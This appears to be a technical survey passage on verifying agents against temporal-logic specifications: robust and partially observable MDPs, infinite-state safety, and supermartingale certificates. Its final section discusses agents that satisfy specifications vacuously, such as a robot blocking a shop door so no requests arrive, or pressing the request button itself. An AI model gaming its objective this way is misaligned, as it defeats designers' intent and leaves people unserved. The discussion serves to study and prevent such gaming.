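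The intervals may include 0 here, because step 1 lets the opponent switch off any transition that the set allows to have probability 0. Deciding whether the best guarantee reaches a given threshold is in NP ∩ coNP, so a program can quickly check a proof of either answer, such as an optimal policy for the agent or the opponent. The problem is at least as hard as solving stochastic parity games, two-player games with chance moves for which nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm.

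An older approach turns the robust MDP into such a game by letting the opponent choose among the corners of each set of permitted distributions. If an action has 10 outcomes, each with a probability between 0.05 and 0.15, the set has 252 corners. With 20 outcomes, each between 0.025 and 0.075, it has 184,756. Asadi and colleagues compared the two approaches with a limit of 120 seconds per problem. On random MDPs and a model of warehouse stock, where the number of outcomes grew with the size of the model, the older approach ran out of time at a few hundred states. The new one solved stock models with up to about 1,200 states. On a grid where each move had at most three outcomes, the older approach was about ten times faster and handled more than 10,000 states.

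### When the agent sees only part of the state

In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent receives observations instead of the state itself. A robot might see that it is beside a shelf, for example, but not which shelf. *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, August 2026) combines partial observation with uncertain probabilities. It assumes independence, changing probabilities and sets with finitely many corners. The choice between fixed and changing probabilities matters even more here than in fully observed models. Bovy and colleagues show that the two can give different optimal rewards in robust POMDPs even where they would agree in robust MDPs.

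Latha and colleagues prove that robust POMDPs and partially observable stochastic games are equivalent for omega-regular properties. To turn a robust POMDP into a game, they add a state for each pair (s, a), where the opponent picks a corner of the set of possible distributions after the agent has chosen a in s. By picking corners at random, the opponent can produce any distribution in the set. The reverse translation is harder because the opponent in a game may observe something new between the agent's move and the opponent's. They therefore insert an extra state in which the agent has only one useful action, so that the opponent makes its observation before choosing the probabilities.

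Known results about games therefore carry over to robust POMDPs. The table lists them for an opponent who sees the whole state. "Almost surely" requires one policy with a guarantee of 1, "limit-surely" requires policies whose guarantees come as close to 1 as desired, and "threshold" requires a policy with a guarantee of at least a given number.

| Property | Agent sees the state: surely, almost surely or limit-surely | Agent sees the state: threshold | Agent sees part: surely | Agent sees part: almost surely | Agent sees part: limit-surely | Agent sees part: threshold |
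|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G safe | linear time | NP ∩ coNP | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
| F goal | linear time | NP ∩ coNP | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable | undecidable |
| G F b | quadratic time | NP ∩ coNP | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable | undecidable |
| F G b | quadratic time | NP ∩ coNP | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |
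| Any omega-regular property | NP ∩ coNP | NP ∩ coNP | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

EXPTIME-complete problems are the hardest that a program can solve in exponential time. For an undecidable problem, no program gives the right answer in every case. The linear and quadratic times apply when the input lists every corner, but that list can be exponentially long. If the opponent also sees only part of the state, the almost-sure questions for F goal and G F b are open.

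The undecidable questions in the table remain so even when the agent knows all the probabilities, so the undecidability comes from partial observation. *Equivalence of Games with Probabilistic Uncertainty and Partial-observation Games* (2012) lists almost-sure satisfaction of F G b among the undecidable problems for ordinary POMDPs. Gimbert and Oualhadj proved that no program can decide whether an agent that observes nothing can get arbitrarily close to certain success, a result that *What is known about the Value 1 Problem for Probabilistic Automata?* (2014) calls surprising.

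### Why partial observation makes questions undecidable

An agent that cannot see its state has to act on a belief, which assigns a probability to each state it might be in. Even with two possible states, there are infinitely many beliefs. Suppose a robot leaves the bay with probability ½ at each attempt but cannot see whether it has left. After n attempts, its belief that it is still at the bay is 1/2ⁿ, so the number of attempts can be worked out from this one probability. Beliefs can therefore store unlimited information, like the memory of an idealised computer, and questions about such computers are often undecidable.

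*Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) presents three proofs of undecidability for the simplest case, an agent that observes nothing. The agent feeds a sequence of inputs to a small random machine, and the question is whether some sequence makes the machine succeed with probability above a threshold. In one proof, by Condon and Lipton, the inputs encode the steps of a computer program, and the machine checks them. The program's counters can grow without limit, so the machine cannot store their values, but it can compare them through probabilities. The chance that n coin tosses all land heads is 1/2ⁿ, so two counts are equal exactly when the corresponding chances are equal. Some sequence then succeeds with high probability if and only if the program eventually halts, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

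No algorithm can give even a rough estimate of the best probability of success in general, because the estimate would settle whether the program halts. In the machines built for this proof, either some sequence succeeds with probability above 1 − ε or every sequence succeeds with probability below ε, and ε can be as small as one likes. Rote also shows that the problem stays undecidable for one fixed machine with 11 states when only the starting probabilities vary.

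The decidable cases in the table are those where the exact numbers in the belief do not matter. To satisfy an objective surely, an agent only needs to track which states are possible, and a finite model has finitely many sets of states. The same is true of reaching a goal almost surely. For F G b, however, an agent might have to take infinitely many risks of leaving b. If it can keep the nth risk below 1/2ⁿ, then with probability 1 it leaves b only finitely many times. If the risks do not shrink fast enough, it may leave b infinitely often, so the answer depends on their exact sizes.

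Limiting the agent's memory makes some of these questions decidable. *The Complexity of Partial-observation Stochastic Parity Games With Finite-memory Strategies* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2014) shows that deciding whether a finite-memory policy can succeed with probability 1 is EXPTIME-complete for all omega-regular properties, although the policy may need an exponential amount of memory. The threshold question remains undecidable even for finite-memory policies, because a successful sequence of inputs is finite and such a policy can produce it. Fixing the amount of memory in advance makes that question decidable too, but a policy with more memory might do better.

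### When the true environment lies outside the set

A robust guarantee covers only the environments in the set. If the true slip probability is 0.003 instead of at most 0.002, the robot's chance of surviving 1,000 ledge steps is 0.05, below the guaranteed 0.14. Over ten steps, the same error lowers the chance from 0.980 to 0.970. More generally, suppose that at each step the true environment and some environment in the set would lead to different next states with probability at most ε. Over H steps they diverge with probability at most Hε, so the true V is at most Hε below the guarantee. For the ledge, ε is 0.001, so V can fall short by at most 0.01 over ten steps, but over 1,000 steps the bound is 1, which rules out no value of V. Over infinitely many steps, a single transition that the set wrongly excludes can reduce V from 1 to 0.

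When an engineer estimates the limits from samples, the guarantee is only probable. The PRISM lecture makes the intervals wide enough that the set contains the true transition function with probability at least 1 − γ, where the engineer chooses the error rate γ. This assumes that the true probabilities stay fixed and that the engineer knows which transitions are possible. If a worn wheel makes slips more likely after the tests, the 1 − γ bound no longer applies.

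A worst-case guarantee that allows the probabilities to change holds in every environment where they stay within the limits at each step, even if they depend on the time of day or on everything that has happened so far. A guarantee that assumes fixed probabilities can fail when they change, so the 0.24 promised for the coin may really be 0.16. Wider limits cover more environments but weaken the guarantee. To promise a 0.9 chance of surviving 1,000 ledge steps, the engineer must be able to rule out every slip probability above about 0.0001.

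## State spaces without firm bounds and noise of any size

The models so far have finitely many states. But a robot's distance from the middle of an aisle is a real number, and the stock in a storeroom may have no fixed upper limit. Models of these quantities have infinitely many states, and several facts about finite models do not hold for them.

### What changes with infinitely many states

Suppose a storeroom's stock of boxes has no upper limit, and at each step it grows by one with probability u and otherwise shrinks by one. The specification requires that the stock never run out. In a finite model, whether a policy satisfies a property with probability 1 depends only on which transitions are possible. Here the same transitions are possible for every u between 0 and 1, but the stock is certain to run out only if u is at most 0.5.

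End-component analysis relies on some states recurring forever. With u = 0.6, the stock can grow forever and visit each level only finitely many times, so the analysis does not cover such a run.

If a finite Markov chain is certain to reach a target from every state, the average number of steps it takes is finite. This need not hold when there are infinitely many states. With u = 0.5, the stock is certain to run out, but the average time until it does is infinite, a classic result that Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) use in their work on certificates.

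There may also be no best policy. Suppose a robot can store any amount of charge and, with n units of it, completes its trip with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ. Charging longer brings this probability arbitrarily close to 1, but no policy achieves 1, because any finite charge leaves some chance of failure and a robot that charges for ever never sets out. In a finite MDP, if policies could get arbitrarily close to probability 1, some policy would achieve it.

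When states are real numbers, a run may never visit the same state twice, so a table with one entry per state is useless. Engineers often divide the space into cells and treat each cell as one state of a finite MDP. In their survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues (2021) warn that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. At 100 cells per dimension, a position on the floor needs 10,000 cells, and a drone with three coordinates and three velocities needs 10¹². Engineers must also bound the error the cells introduce and decide how to treat states beyond the outermost cells.

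### Normal noise and a bounded safe set

Let x be a robot's distance in centimetres from a line painted along the aisle, negative on the left and positive on the right. At each step the steering halves the distance, and bumps in the floor add a random push w:

x′ = 0.5x + w

Here w is standard normal noise, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a push of any size is possible. The robot must always stay within 5 cm of the line, so the safe set runs from −5 to 5.

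The robot is safest exactly on the line, where only a push of more than 5 cm can take it out of the safe set. The probability of such a push is about 0.00000057 at each step. The risk is higher from any other safe position, rising to about 0.006 at the edge. The chance of staying in the safe set for n steps is therefore at most (1 − 0.00000057)ⁿ, which falls below one half by about 1.2 million steps and tends to 0 as n grows. The actual chance falls below one half after about 47,000 steps, because the robot is usually some way off the line.

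With limits of −10 and 10 and one step per second, the robot has an even chance of staying inside for more than four billion years, but the satisfaction probability V is still 0.

### When failure is certain

Noise of unlimited size can make eventual failure certain, but it does not always do so. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti, 2022) states that with such noise the probability of entering any unsafe region over an unbounded horizon is "trivially 1". This is true for leaving a bounded safe set in the systems the paper studies, where every step adds noise with the same distribution, but not in general.

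The stock of boxes shows what can go wrong with the argument. Let u = 0.6, start with one box, and let r be the probability that the stock ever runs out. With probability 0.4 it runs out on the first step. With probability 0.6 it rises to two, and then it has to fall by one twice, each time with probability r. So

r = 0.4 + 0.6r²

which has the solutions 2/3 and 1. The probability of running out within n steps starts at 0 and, by the same equation, can never rise past 2/3, so r = 2/3. With probability 1/3, the stock never runs out.

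Failure is not certain even when the noise is normal and therefore unbounded. Suppose x′ = x + 1 + w, where w is the noise, and x must stay above 0. A run that starts at 1 stays safe for ever with probability at least 0.86. Its average position moves one unit further from 0 at every step, so the probability of failing at each step shrinks fast enough that the sum over all steps stays below 1.

Abate and Ichtchenko start from a general result known as Orey's theorem. Applied to safety, it implies that a run is certain to leave the safe set if there is a fixed number δ above 0 such that the probability of ever leaving is at least δ from every safe state. Conversely, if leaving is certain from every safe state, the condition holds because each of those probabilities is 1. Some risk in each state is not enough, because the risk may have no lower bound above 0. For example, the stock runs out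 from k boxes with probability (2/3)ᵏ, which is always positive but approaches 0 as k grows.

For a system x′ = f(x) + noise, failure is certain if all of the following hold:

- the safe set is bounded, and f does not take its states arbitrarily far away;
- the noise is independent from step to step and can be arbitrarily large;
- the noise does not fade, either over time or in some part of the safe set.

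The last condition is easy to overlook. In x′ = 0.5x + 0.1xw, w is normally distributed, but its effect shrinks as x approaches 0, so a run that starts at 1 stays between −5 and 5 forever with probability at least 0.96. Failure can also be certain when the safe set is unbounded. If the steering robot's only unsafe region is between 8 and 9 cm from the line, the safe set is unbounded, but the robot keeps returning to the line, and after each return the noise may push it into that region.

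### Four ways around the zero

When V is 0 for every policy, specifiers usually change the model or the horizon.

Some papers assume that the state set is closed under the dynamics, meaning that no transition leads out of it. This assumption suits a tank, whose level cannot go below empty. But for the steering robot with a state set from −5 to 5, it contradicts the equation for the dynamics and takes for granted what the specification is supposed to require.

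Others stop the process at the boundary, and the result depends on where they stop it. Mathiesen and colleagues freeze a run at its first state outside the state set, so leaving counts as a failure. Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2025), in *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, freeze it at its last state inside, so the run never leaves. If the steering robot's state set and safe set both run from −5 to 5, V is 0 with the first convention and 1 with the second.

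Under the second convention, a guarantee "for all time" may cover only about ten steps of actual movement, as in one of Oumer and colleagues' examples. The system is x′ = 0.5x + 0.05w with normal noise, a state set from 0 to 3, starting states from 2 to 2.3 and an unsafe region from 1.6 to 1.9. The first step takes the state to about 1, far below the unsafe region. The state then roughly halves at each step until noise pushes it below 0, usually within about ten steps, and the model freezes it there. The probability of ever entering the unsafe region is about 10⁻¹⁹. If the model let the state keep moving after it fell below 0, the state would eventually enter the unsafe region with probability 1, though the wait would be extremely long.

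A third option is to truncate the noise by assuming that no push exceeds some limit. If the limit is 2.5 cm, the steering robot can never leave the safe set, since 0.5 × 5 + 2.5 = 5. If the limit is 2.6 cm, a series of large pushes in one direction can push it out of the set, and V is 0. Under the normal distribution, a push of more than 2.5 cm occurs about once in 80 steps, so the 2.5 cm limit would be easy to refute with data. A limit of 6 cm would be very hard to refute, but V would still be 0. Real bumps do have some maximum size, and the normal distribution is itself a guess about pushes that nobody has observed.

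With a finite horizon, engineers can keep the noise as it is, and V changes gradually. It also matters much less what they assume about the rarest pushes. The table gives V for the steering robot, starting on the line:

| Model | V of "always between −5 and 5" |
|---|---|
| normal noise, infinite horizon | 0 |
| frozen at the first state outside | 0 |
| frozen at the last state inside | 1 |
| noise cut off at 2.5 | 1 |
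| noise cut off at 2.6 | 0 |
| normal noise, 1,000 steps | 0.985 |
| normal noise, 100,000 steps | 0.23 |

A discrete-time model with a finite horizon leaves out what happens after the last step and between steps, so a robot that leaves the safe set and returns before the next measurement counts as safe. Xue (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification*, avoids the gap between steps by treating time as continuous and judging the whole path up to a deadline.

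### Barrier certificates

Nobody can compute V state by state for infinitely many states. A barrier certificate replaces that computation with a single function B, which gives every state a danger score. The name supermartingale certificate refers to the main condition on it, since a supermartingale is a random process whose expected next value is never above its current value. For an infinite horizon, Oumer and colleagues state four conditions:

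1. B(x) ≥ 0 for every state x.
2. B(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state.
3. B(x) ≤ γ for every starting state, where γ is between 0 and 1.
4. From every safe state x, the expected value of B at the next state is at most B(x).

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most γ. If each run stops when it first becomes unsafe, condition 4 implies that the expected score after any number of steps is still at most γ. Unsafe runs have a score of at least 1 and no run has a negative score, so the total probability of unsafe runs is at most γ. This bound holds for every number of steps, so it also holds for the probability of ever becoming unsafe.

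For the stock of boxes with u = 0.6, the function B(k) = (2/3)ᵏ is a certificate. It is never negative, and it equals 1 when the stock is empty. From k boxes, its expected value at the next step is

0.6 × (2/3)ᵏ⁺¹ + 0.4 × (2/3)ᵏ⁻¹ = (0.4 + 0.6) × (2/3)ᵏ = (2/3)ᵏ

so condition 4 holds exactly. A stock that starts with one box runs out with probability at most 2/3, which is the true value, and one that starts with ten runs out with probability at most 0.017. The certificate also works when u is unknown and changes from step to step, as long as it is never below 0.6, because a higher u only lowers the expected score.

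The two probabilities given earlier for normal noise also come from certificates. For x′ = x + 1 + w, the function e^(−2x) keeps the same expected value at every step, and it is 0.14 at x = 1. For x′ = 0.5x + 0.1xw, the expected value of x²/25 after each step is 0.26 times its current value, and x²/25 starts at 0.04.

The steering robot has no useful certificate of this kind, because its true failure probability is 1 and so γ has to be 1. Mathiesen and colleagues therefore let the expected score rise by up to β per step. The probability of failure within H steps is then at most γ + βH. They state the second condition only for unsafe states inside the state set, although their definition of safety also counts leaving that set as a failure. If every state in the set were safe, B = 0 would meet their conditions and give a failure bound of 0, even if the system could leave the set. The bound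 covers such exits only if B is also at least 1 outside the set.

With this correction, the quality of the bound depends heavily on the choice of B. For the steering robot starting on the line, three choices give these bounds on the probability of failure:

| B(x) | β | Within 100 steps | Within 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| x²/25 | 0.04 | no useful bound | no useful bound |
| x⁴/625 | 0.0058 | 0.58 | no useful bound |
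| e^(0.32x² − 8) | 0.00024 | 0.024 | 0.24 |
| true probability | | 0.0015 | 0.015 |

All three are valid certificates, but even the best bound is about 16 times too high. A weak guarantee may therefore reflect a poorly chosen function more than a dangerous system. In Oumer and colleagues' example with starting states from 2 to 2.3, polynomials of degree 3, 6 and 10 certify safety probabilities of 0.006, 0.108 and 0.389, although the true value in their frozen model is within about 10⁻¹⁹ of 1. They propose replacing the single function with several simpler ones, only one of which has to be a supermartingale.

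Mathiesen and colleagues train a neural network to serve as B, then check the conditions by dividing the state set into regions and bounding the network on each. On a model of a vehicle, they certified a safety probability of 87% with their network, while a standard search for polynomials certified 0% or ran out of computing resources. Dividing the state set brings back some of the extra computation that a grid requires, although they refine only the regions where the bounds are loose.

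Xue shows that, in his continuous-time setting, a polynomial certificate exists if the probability of leaving the safe set before the deadline is below the permitted level by some margin from every starting state. He assumes that the safe set is bounded with a smooth boundary and that the noise acts in every direction throughout it. When polynomials describe the system and the sets, and under some further technical assumptions, searching through higher and higher degrees eventually finds a certificate. Nobody knows in advance what degree is enough, so failure at degree 10 may mean that the system is unsafe or that degree 12 would have worked.

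### Certificates for "again and again"

A barrier certificate proves only that a run stays out of unsafe states. The property "deliver again and again" also needs a proof of progress. Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, give the first certificates that bound the satisfaction probability of any omega-regular property in an infinite-state system. They combine the system with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, as in the translation into rewards, and use two functions:

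- The safety function starts at or below a negative number η and is at least 0 wherever the automaton can no longer accept. While it is negative, it falls by at least ε per step on average, and its change in one step always lies in an interval of length M.
- The progress function is never negative. It falls by at least a fixed amount per step on average, except at accepting states, where it may rise by a limited amount.

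The safety function stays negative forever with probability at least 1 − e^(8ηε/M²). If it does, the progress function cannot keep falling without going below 0, so the run almost surely reaches accepting states infinitely often.

Their example is a walk on the real line that starts between 2 and 3. Each step is uniformly random between −2 and 1, and a walk that passes 100 stops there permanently. The property is that the walk is at or below 0 again and again. Their safety function is (5/16)x − 9, which is below −8 at the start and reaches 0 at x = 28.8. On average, a step lowers x by 0.5 and the function by 5/32, and M = 1 is large enough to bound the function's changes. The probability of failure is therefore at most e^(−10), or about 0.00005. Their program found certificates for a probability of 0.9999 on this and ten similar problems, the slowest in under three minutes, but all were random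 walks in one dimension.

The limit on changes in one step rules out adding normally distributed noise to the state. Such noise can carry the state anywhere in a single step, so the safety function would have to be bounded, and a bounded function cannot keep falling by at least ε per step on average. The method can also fail to prove a property that holds. If the stock of boxes grows or shrinks with equal probability, it is certain to run out, but no progress function can prove this. A progress function that starts at c and falls by at least ε per step on average would reach its target within c/ε steps on average, but the average time for the stock to run out is infinite.

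Abate and Ichtchenko close this gap for countably infinite state spaces, such as those with unbounded whole-number counters. They write an omega-regular property as a list of pairs (A, B), each of which requires a run to visit A only finitely often or B infinitely often. To prove it, one chooses a region I and, for each pair, a region J inside I but outside A, and shows three things:

1. From every state in J, the probability of ever returning to A is at most some fixed number below 1.
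2. From every state in I, the run almost surely reaches B or J, or leaves I.
3. The run stays in I for ever with probability at least p.

The property then holds with probability at least p. After each visit to J, the run has at least a fixed positive chance of never visiting A again, so a run that visits J infinitely often almost surely visits A only finitely often.

The paper illustrates this with a casino that lends money. A gambler with no debt bets 1 dollar at a time on a fair coin. A gambler in debt can borrow without limit, but the coin is then biased against them, so that they win with probability 0.4, for example. The claim is that, with probability 1, the gambler is eventually in debt forever. Here A is the set of states without debt, B is empty, I contains every state and J is the set of states in debt.

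For the first condition, we can use the probability of ever getting out of a debt of k dollars, which is (2/3)ᵏ, the same function as for the boxes. For the second, let W be the gambler's wealth plus 1, or 0 if the gambler is in debt. Because the coin is fair, W stays the same on average until the gambler falls into debt. A non-negative quantity that does not grow on average almost surely does not tend to infinity, so W keeps returning below some level. Each time it does, a losing streak of bounded length would put the gambler in debt, so this almost surely happens eventually. The average time until it happens is infinite, but that is not a problem because W, unlike the progress function of Henzinger and colleagues, does not have to fall on average.

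Abate and Ichtchenko prove that such a certificate always exists when the property holds with probability 1. If the property holds with a lower probability p, a certificate exists for p − ε for every ε > 0. In their proof, I is the set of states from which the property still holds with probability at least 1/(k + 1), and the gap between p and the certified probability shrinks to 0 as k grows.

Abate and Ichtchenko's theorem assumes that the transition probabilities and the policy are already fixed. It guarantees that a certificate exists but gives no method for finding one. No method could work in every case, because with unbounded counters, as with partial observation, it would have to decide whether computer programs halt. The division into three conditions also works for real-valued states, but they obtain complete certificates only for countable state spaces, because the known rules they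 use for the second condition are complete only there.

### Rewards that produce a certificate

A reinforcement learning algorithm often estimates a function of the state anyway, namely the value function, which gives the expected discounted reward from each state under a given policy. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, prove that with suitable rewards this function encodes a certificate. For a pair (A, B), the agent gets a reward of 1 at every step spent in B or in a set of states from which the run never visits A or B again. If the discount factor is γ, no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ). The certificate is

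W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − value of s

As a run gets closer to its next reward, its value rises on average, so W falls.

The theorem applies only if the policy already satisfies the property almost surely, the run starts in a region that it never leaves, and the average time from A to the next reward is bounded within that region. This reward design requires knowing from which states the policy never visits A or B again. A second design rewards the agent in B, penalizes it in the rest of A, and does not discount rewards while the run is outside both. The engineer can then write the rewards from the specification, but the ratio of reward to penalty depends on a bound on the average number of steps in A before reaching B. If that bound is 7 and γ = 0.99, the reward must be at least 8.4 times the penalty.

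Their continuous example resembles the steering robot, except that the noise lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The state starts at 100 and must eventually stay between −1 and 1 forever, without going below −1 first. It enters that range within seven steps, because 100/2⁷ plus the largest possible accumulated noise of 0.2 is still below 1. If the noise were normally distributed, the state would leave that range repeatedly, so the property would have probability 0 and the theorem would not apply to any policy.

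Abate and colleagues tested both designs on a 20-by-20 grid with eight specifications. For each specification, they took one policy that satisfies it almost surely and one that does not. The certificates passed the check for all eight satisfying policies and failed it for the other eight, including one that succeeds with probability 0.83. But the researchers calculated the value functions exactly from known transition probabilities, and left approximating them in infinite state spaces to future work.

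Approximating the value function could be difficult when rewards are far away. If the average time to the next reward can be as long as 1,000 steps and γ is 0.99, the theorem guarantees only that W falls by about 0.0000004 per step on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. An estimate of the value function has to be more accurate than that to show reliably that W is falling.

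## Agents whose actions change the conditions of the specification

Many specifications require the agent to respond to an event, such as a customer's request. The agent can often influence whether the request comes, and preventing it may be easier than responding to it, though the designer usually thinks of the request as coming from outside.

### The robot in the doorway

Suppose a robot works at a collection desk. Customers come in through a door and ask for parcels, and whenever a request arrives, the robot must eventually serve it:

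G(request → F served)

A robot that fetches the parcels has a satisfaction probability V of 0.95, because in 5% of runs its lift breaks permanently while a customer is waiting. If the robot instead parks in the doorway, no customer can enter, so "request" is never true, every run satisfies the formula, and V is 1. An agent that maximises V will therefore learn to block the door.

A more reliable lift would not change this. If it broke in one run in a million, serving would have a V of 0.999999, and blocking would still have a higher one. A more faithful translation into rewards doesn't help either, because it makes the agent more likely to find the policy with the highest V, which is to block the door.

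In model checking, this is called vacuous satisfaction. Beer and colleagues described a way to detect it for a limited class of formulas, and Kupferman and Vardi extended the method in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (1999). Their example is "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which holds vacuously in a system that never sends requests. They check whether every part of the formula affects its truth value in the system. Without requests, "grant" has no effect, since the formula would stay true even if grants were impossible. They also look for an "interesting witness", a run that satisfies the formula and contains a request.

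Vacuity in model checking may point to an error in the model or the formula. A reinforcement learning agent can produce vacuity by optimising, even when the model of its environment is accurate.

Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that people who verify systems do not consider every case of vacuity a problem. For example, a robot that prevents fires by keeping boxes away from the heater vacuously satisfies "whenever a fire starts, the robot eventually raises the alarm", G(fire → F alarm), and its owner would be pleased. This formula has the same structure as the one about requests, so the designer has to specify separately which events the agent may prevent.

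### Measuring vacuity in a learned policy

Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, measures vacuity in policies trained from temporal formulas. One example uses FrozenLake, a standard test in which an agent crosses a grid with holes in it. The formula is

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset)

Two paths reach the goal in eight moves without touching a hole. One passes through a cell labelled "act" and later through one labelled "reset", while the other avoids "act". Both have a V of 1 and earn the same reward. To tell them apart, Bacchiani makes "reset" impossible, which turns the last clause into G ¬act. Only the path that avoids "act" satisfies this stricter formula, so its success did not depend on the reset clause.

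The vacuity score of a policy is the probability that a run satisfies the stricter formula, given that it satisfies the original one. Suppose customers try to come in on 90% of shifts and the serving robot fails on 5% of all shifts. It succeeds on the other 95%, including the 10% without customers, so its score is 10/95, or about 0.11, compared with 1 for the blocking robot.

The environment can also cause a high score, for instance if hardly anyone comes to the shop. To account for this, Bacchiani computes the lowest score among all policies whose V is at least some number η. If no policy serves customers more reliably than the serving robot, this minimum is about 0.11 for η = 0.95, so the blocking robot's score of 1 was avoidable. But for η = 1, only policies that keep everyone out qualify, and the minimum is 1. Whether the vacuity counts as avoidable depends on how much satisfaction probability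 the auditor would give up to avoid it.

Another way to test whether a clause influenced training is to weaken it, retrain the agent and compare the policies. Bacchiani proves that this test can be invalid because the same policy may be perfect under both objectives. If the designer drops the request clause, every policy has a V of 1, including the one that blocks the door, so whether the retrained robot still blocks the door depends only on how the algorithm breaks ties.

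### Assumptions that the agent can break

Requirements often have the form "if the environment behaves as assumed, the system meets its guarantees". This form is common in reactive synthesis, in which a program computes a strategy for the system from a formula. Reactive synthesis usually treats the environment as an opponent rather than a source of random events, so the strategy has to work whatever the environment does.

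Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this with a coach who promises to win a match provided that none of the players gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by injuring a player. They also give a formal example, with r for a request and g for a grant:

(G F r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g)

Here W is "weak until", which is like U but also allows waiting forever. The environment must send infinitely many requests but must not repeat a request before a grant, and the system must grant every request at the next step. A system that never grants anything satisfies the whole formula, because after the first request the environment can only stay silent forever, which breaks its first assumption, or send another request, which breaks its second.

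Engineers often use a restricted class of specifications called GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1", because computing strategies for it is fast. Its main condition, which also appears in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026), is

(G F a₁ ∧ … ∧ G F aₘ) → (G F g₁ ∧ … ∧ G F gₙ)

In words, if every assumption a holds infinitely often, every guarantee g must too. GR(1) specifications can also contain safety properties, and the system must keep its safety guarantees for at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. This rules out a system that never grants anything, because it misses a required grant before the environment has broken any safety assumption. But if the duty is G(r → F g), which sets no deadline, no finite prefix can violate it. Bloem and colleagues point out that the system can then get away with never granting anything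 again.

They want a system to satisfy the implication, but also to fulfil its guarantees as well as possible when assumptions fail, keep trying when it cannot force success, and let or help the environment meet the assumptions. They express these preferences as payoffs for the four possible outcomes. The last two columns below apply three of their payoff schemes to the doorway example, where the assumption is "customers keep coming" and only a blocked door can stop them.

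| Payoff scheme | Both hold | Only the guarantee holds | Only the assumption holds | Neither holds | Serving robot's average | Blocking robot's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard implication | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Error-resilient | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.9 | 2 |
| Cooperative | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.75 |

Only the cooperative scheme favours the serving robot. Bloem and colleagues intend only the order of the payoffs to matter, but when outcomes are random, an agent maximises the average payoff, so the sizes of the payoffs matter too. If the lift broke in more than a third of runs, the blocking robot would have the higher average payoff even under the cooperative scheme.

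### Leaving the environment able to keep its assumptions

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, show that standard tools produce strategies of this kind. In their example, a robot shares a maze of three columns and two rows with a moving obstacle. The robot must visit the upper left and lower right corners again and again, on the assumption that the obstacle visits the other two corners again and again. Walls force both of them to use the middle column to change rows. The GR(1) tool slugs found a strategy in which the robot waits for the obstacle to leave the lower left corner, moves in and stays there for ever. The obstacle can never return to that corner, so the assumption fails and the robot no longer has to visit its own two corners.

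Majumdar and colleagues add a requirement, which they call non-conflictingness, that the environment must still have some way to meet its "again and again" assumptions after every finite prefix. The robot in the corner violates this requirement, while a robot that takes turns with the obstacle satisfies it.

No LTL formula can express this requirement, because it concerns what could have happened as well as what did. On a day when no customers come, the labels are the same whether the door is open or blocked. A formula that accepts such a day with the door open must therefore also accept one with the door blocked.

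The algorithm for non-conflicting strategies has the same worst-case complexity as the standard one, but it was about ten times slower on the mazes. The standard algorithm returned a blocking strategy for all five mazes. In the maze with three columns and twenty rows, this strategy had 64 states, compared with 5,799 for the non-conflicting one. When the obstacle could jump over the robot, which made blocking impossible, the standard strategy grew to 3,926 states, while the non-conflicting one barely changed, at 6,000. The standard strategy was therefore smaller in the original maze mostly because blocking is a much simpler task.

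The requirement assumes that the environment can use any opportunity the system leaves it. If the obstacle had to recharge in one corner before going to the other, a non-conflicting robot might still stand between it and the charger. Random arrivals cause another problem. A robot that leaves the doorway free for one second a day is non-conflicting, because a customer could always arrive in that second, but in practice it would serve almost nobody.

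Other remedies change the environment's role or what counts as a solution:

- Bloem and colleagues describe a check called assumption compatibility, which requires that the environment can meet its assumptions whatever the system does. The shop fails this check as long as the robot can block its only door, so the owner might add a second one.
- *Most General Winning Secure Equilibria Synthesis in Graph Games* (2024) treats the environment as another player with its own objective, and computes strategies for the system that allow the environment to satisfy its assumptions.
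- Muvvala and Lahijanian (2024), in *Admissibility Over Winning*, compute robot strategies that aim to win and cooperate when possible, and otherwise to avoid violations and remain "hopeful".
- *LTL Reactive Synthesis with a Few Hints* (2023) lets users supply examples of the behaviour they want. An example in which a customer arrives and the robot serves them would rule out a robot that never leaves the doorway.

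### Repairing the doorway formula

A designer might first try to repair the formula itself by requiring requests to keep arriving:

G(request → F served) ∧ G F request

The blocking robot's V is now 0, but a robot's V now also falls when customers leave on their own. Suppose that, with probability 0.3 and independently of the lift, a rival shop opens and takes all the customers. The serving robot's V then falls from 0.95 to 0.665, although its service is as good as before. A robot that locks one customer in and serves them for ever would have a V of 0.95, as would one that presses the request button itself, so optimising V favours both over honest service. If the shop is certain to close one day, an honest robot has a V of 0 however well it serves.

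F request is a weaker requirement than G F request, since it requires only one request. But if each delivery carries some risk of breaking the lift, the best policy is to admit one customer, serve them and then block the door. If we instead make G F request an assumption, as in G F request → G(request → F served), the robot can satisfy the formula by blocking the door from the start, because that makes the assumption false.

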